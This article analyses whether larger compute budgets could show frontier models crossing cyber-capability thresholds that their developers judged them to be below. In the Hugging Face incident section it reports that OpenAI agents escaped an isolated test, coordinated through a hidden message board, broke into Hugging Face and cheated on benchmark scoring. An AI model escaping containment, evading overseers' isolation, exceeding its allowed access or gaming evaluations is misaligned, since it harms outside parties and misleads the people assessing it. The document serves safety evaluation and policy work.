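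xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes a cybersecurity assessment under the company's safety framework and describes two ways of running the model, one with a single agent. As with Deep Think, a finding that the single-agent mode is below a cyber threshold would not automatically apply to a mode in which several agents share the work, because together they can use much more compute on the same attack.

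## Has a larger budget been shown to reverse a below-threshold judgement?

There does not seem to be a confirmed case of a larger budget showing that a model met a cyber threshold its developer had judged it to be below. OpenAI's models have crossed both of its cyber thresholds, High in February 2026 and Critical in September, but each time the model was new. A larger budget could plausibly have changed OpenAI's judgement of GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to break into the AI company Hugging Face. The attack showed how much large teams of agents can do, but OpenAI has not announced a change to any model's rating because of it.

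### What would count as a confirmed case?

A confirmed case would have to meet four conditions:

1. The developer published a judgement that the model was below the threshold.
2. Someone later tested the same model against the same definition of the threshold.
3. The later test had a larger budget but similar targets, tools, scaffold and safeguards.
4. The model did what the threshold describes, without cheating.

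Testers often change several things at once, which makes the third condition hard to meet. A single long run avoids this problem because if the model first succeeds after the point where the original test would have stopped, the success is due to the extra budget.

A higher test score from a larger budget would not prove that a model is over the threshold. OpenAI's indicative thresholds and Google's alert threshold are proxies, and a model that crosses one may still lack the capability that the framework describes. Crossing a proxy could still change how OpenAI treats the model, because OpenAI applies safeguards when it cannot rule a capability out.

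Findings that scores rise with budget are even weaker evidence that a larger budget can reverse a below-threshold judgement. AISI warned that a larger token budget "could cross capability thresholds", but its example was hypothetical, and it did not retest any developer's judgement.

In the table, "plausible" means some evidence suggests the budget held the model back near the threshold. "Unlikely" means the evidence points to another cause, and "untestable" means too little is public to tell.

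| Model and threshold | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, High | Untestable | No published scores for longer attempts |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, High | Plausible | Close to the next model on one key test, where longer work seems to help |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Critical | Plausible | Built parts of exploits, but may have lacked the judgement to finish them |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, cyber CCL | Unlikely | Google kept a much stronger model below the same level |
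| Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, cyber CCL | Untestable | Step limits not published |

### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex

OpenAI judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex to be below High, then tested both again to compare them with newer models. In December 2025, it reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had passed nine of 11 cyber range scenarios, one more than GPT-5.2-Codex. This retest and the February 2026 retest of GPT-5.2-Codex added scenarios rather than attempts, so neither shows what effect a larger budget would have had.

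OpenAI's explanation of the models' progress gives some reason to suspect that the budget affected their results. OpenAI attributed much of their improvement on CVE-Bench to their ability to keep working across several context windows. It described the search for vulnerabilities as an "almost brute-force approach" in which a model runs many commands and tries different tools. Longer attempts should help with this kind of work.

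GPT-5.2-Codex would also have matched GPT-5.3-Codex on CVE-Bench if longer attempts had turned about three of its roughly 13 failed runs into successes. Whether longer attempts could have done that depends on why the runs failed. OpenAI wrote that even occasional mistakes are incompatible with High if they form a consistent pattern. More tokens might not prevent such mistakes, but they could help a model that had run out of tokens. OpenAI did not say how many of the failed runs had reached a limit.

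Even if a larger budget had let GPT-5.2-Codex match GPT-5.3-Codex's CVE-Bench score, OpenAI might not have treated it as High, because GPT-5.3-Codex also did much better on the cyber range. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that even GPT-5.3-Codex met the definition of High. A larger budget could therefore plausibly have led OpenAI to treat GPT-5.2-Codex as High, but there is less reason to think it would have proved that the model had the capability.

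OpenAI published no scores for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on attempts longer than 10 context windows, so there is too little evidence to say whether a larger budget would reverse the below-threshold judgement.

The best-known criticism of OpenAI from this period concerned how it handled GPT-5.3-Codex, a model it already treated as High, not whether it had underrated earlier models. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it launched the model, according to Fortune (2026). An outside group may have retested one of the earlier models without attracting much attention, so the lack of a well-known rerun is only weak evidence that none exists.

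### GPT-5.6 Sol

Sol fell short of the Critical threshold, but it built parts of exploits for hardened software and did better on known flaws with more compute. In *GPT-5.6*, thezvi observed that Sol's score on ExploitBench rose past 70% with no clear sign of stopping there. Based on OpenAI's description of the tests on real software, he thought Sol had got reasonably close to a complete exploit but could not put all the steps together.

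There is also good evidence that the budget was not the main problem. OpenAI had already let Sol work for days with a large amount of compute, and OpenAI blamed the failures mostly on poor judgement. Sol also failed every attempt at AISI's Zero Energy range, which both Astra models solved.

The wording of the threshold makes a reversal harder to prove. One way to reach Critical is to build exploits for "many" hardened systems. If a larger budget gave Sol a 20% chance against each of ten hardened programs, Sol would break into about two. Reasonable people could disagree about whether two counts as "many".

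thezvi's main doubt was about how readily OpenAI uses the Critical label, not about the budget. He thought that Anthropic's Mythos would qualify as Critical, and he suggested that OpenAI would have to be trying rather hard to avoid the label if it disagreed. But he treated Sol's failure to produce a working exploit as a strong reason to keep it below Critical.

### The Gemini models

Google came closer than OpenAI to testing whether a larger budget could reverse a below-threshold judgement. It doubled Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempts at each hard challenge but still judged the model below the cyber CCL. It had also changed that level's definition in the meantime, so even a different judgement would not have met the second condition for a confirmed case.

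A limit above 40 steps might have raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, but probably not enough to change Google's judgement that the model was below the critical capability level (CCL). Google also judged the much stronger Gemini 3 Pro to be below the CCL, so a larger budget would have had to make 2.5 Pro more capable than 3 Pro.

Google's comparison of Gemini 3.1 Pro with and without Deep Think is some evidence against a reversal for that model, because the result was negative for the same model and threshold. The evidence is not conclusive, because Google did not publish the step limits for that comparison or for the multi-stage attacks that Gemini 3 Pro failed.

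### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model comparable in scale to Sol. Sol's agents played a smaller part, reproducing an attack that other agents had developed and copying some private evaluation data. Both models were running without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products.

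The agents were working on the ExploitGym benchmark. OpenAI meant to keep them apart, but they found a way to leave messages for one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used this message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR concluded that the agents were mostly looking for ways to cheat on the benchmark, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the benchmark.

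METR's account is also limited because its investigators had a few days to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the work to AI agents that were often unreliable.

#### What a team can do that separate attempts cannot

The agents shared what they found, which made their many separate attempts closer to one very large attempt. METR found that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone, often because some of them ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk. The usual pass@k formula therefore does not apply, because it assumes that attempts are independent.

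Suppose an attack has five steps, and an agent has a 10% chance of working out each one. A single agent would complete the attack about once in 100,000 attempts, so the chance that at least one of 700 agents working separately succeeds is only 0.7%. If 50 agents instead all try each step and share what they find, the chance that at least one solves a given step is more than 99%, and the chance that the team completes all five is about 97%.

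Real teams are less efficient than this. The agents sometimes duplicated or disrupted one another's work, and some refused to take part. But the example shows why a developer cannot use many isolated attempts to rule out what a team could do with the same total number of tokens.

A well-funded attacker could probably afford a team of 700 agents. OpenAI has not published what the agents cost to run, and some had reasoning budgets far larger than its products offer. If each had cost $1,000, the team would have cost $700,000, well below the $10 million that Noam Brown thinks a state could spend.

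#### Did the attack contradict a rating?

Sol probably isn't a case of a larger budget reversing a below-threshold judgement, because OpenAI had already rated it High, meaning it could automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that cyber benchmarks and expert assessments had already given reason to expect that frontier models could carry out such an attack.

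OpenAI's technical report on the incident raises some doubt because it describes the agents as having successfully attacked "hardened production environments", which is close to the wording of the Critical threshold. But the internal model did most of the work, and some of Sol's agents relied on methods or credentials that others had found, so the attack does not show what Sol could have done alone. On 7 August, more than two weeks after disclosing its role in the incident, OpenAI repeated that it had assessed Sol as High rather than Critical.

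The internal model is a harder case because its agents found previously unknown flaws and carried out a long attack that no person had planned. This resembles the second Critical condition, which covers novel, complete attacks on hardened targets. The incident would come close to a confirmed reversal if OpenAI had tested the model's agents separately and published a judgement that the model was below Critical, but no such judgement appears to be public.

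OpenAI locked away the model's weights and stopped training it. In July, OpenAI had promised to review the incident with its Safety Advisory Group under the Preparedness Framework, but does not seem to have published the outcome. On 1 September, OpenAI called Astra the first model it was designating as Critical, which implies it had not given the internal model that rating. METR investigated how the agents behaved and worked together, not which threshold they had reached.

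#### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November 2026. The opening allegations in the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concern weak safeguards, poor monitoring and misleading statements about safety. They do not dispute Sol's High rating, and the state's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" does not require the rating to be wrong. The state bases that claim on the allegation that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment anyway.

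Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

The internal model's rating could still become relevant because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for Critical models during development. Evidence that the model had reached that level might strengthen the state's case.

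### Other reasons a score might rise

Cheating is the most serious alternative explanation, because a larger budget gives a model more time to cheat. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they used more reasoning effort. About 22% of the ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. A larger budget cannot help a model solve an impossible task, but it can produce a false success if the scoring is too lenient. According to METR, OpenAI's scorer would have accepted answers that the agents had worked out without exploiting the target.

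METR had a similar problem when it measured Sol's time horizon on software tasks at 50% reliability. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. That difference is more than 20-fold, while the rise in cyber time horizons that AISI saw with a larger token budget was sevenfold. METR did not consider any of its figures for Sol robust. Evaluators would therefore need to check carefully how a model succeeded before claiming that extra budget had carried it over a threshold.

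A better scaffold could also be responsible. A tester who adds context compaction and raises the token limit at the same time cannot tell how much each contributed.

Contamination works differently when testers rerun an old model. If its weights have not changed, the model cannot have learned new solutions, but it may be able to find them online. A vulnerability that was unknown in 2025 could have a published exploit by 2026. Testers would have to block web access or use new vulnerabilities, which might be easier or harder than the originals.

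Saturated tests can hide the effect of a larger attempt budget. Sol scored 96.7% on OpenAI's CTFs, as thezvi reports, so extra attempts could have added little. An unchanged score on such a test isn't evidence that a larger budget would fail to raise scores on a harder one.

The simplest explanation for the two threshold crossings that did happen is a better AI model in each case. GPT-5.3-Codex had the same number of cyber range trials as its predecessor, and Astra did more than Sol with fewer tokens, which a larger budget alone cannot explain.

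### Do the developers' safeguards against error work?

OpenAI and Google do not let one score decide a rating, so one badly chosen token limit is less likely to cause a mistake. This approach offers less protection if most of the tests share a weakness, such as stopping too early or keeping agents apart. It also makes a judgement hard to disprove, since no published result would automatically reverse it.

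The second defence is precaution, which OpenAI applied to both GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra. For Astra, this meant pausing internal work that did not meet the new security requirements, and later delaying parts of the model's development and release.

In both cases, however, strong test results prompted the caution. The possibility that its tests were too short does not appear to have led OpenAI to place any model above a cyber threshold. OpenAI ruled out Critical for Sol even though Sol had built parts of exploits and an attacker might have spent more than OpenAI did. Precaution can compensate for a small budget only if the developer treats the budget as a reason for doubt.

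The lack of a confirmed case is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because few people could produce one. A developer has little reason to spend heavily on retesting an old model after releasing a stronger one. Outsiders usually get a version that refuses much of the work, as Kassianik and colleagues did when they tested Sol. METR had access to a "railfree" version of Sol, but it tested software and research tasks, and its confidentiality agreement required OpenAI to approve what it published.
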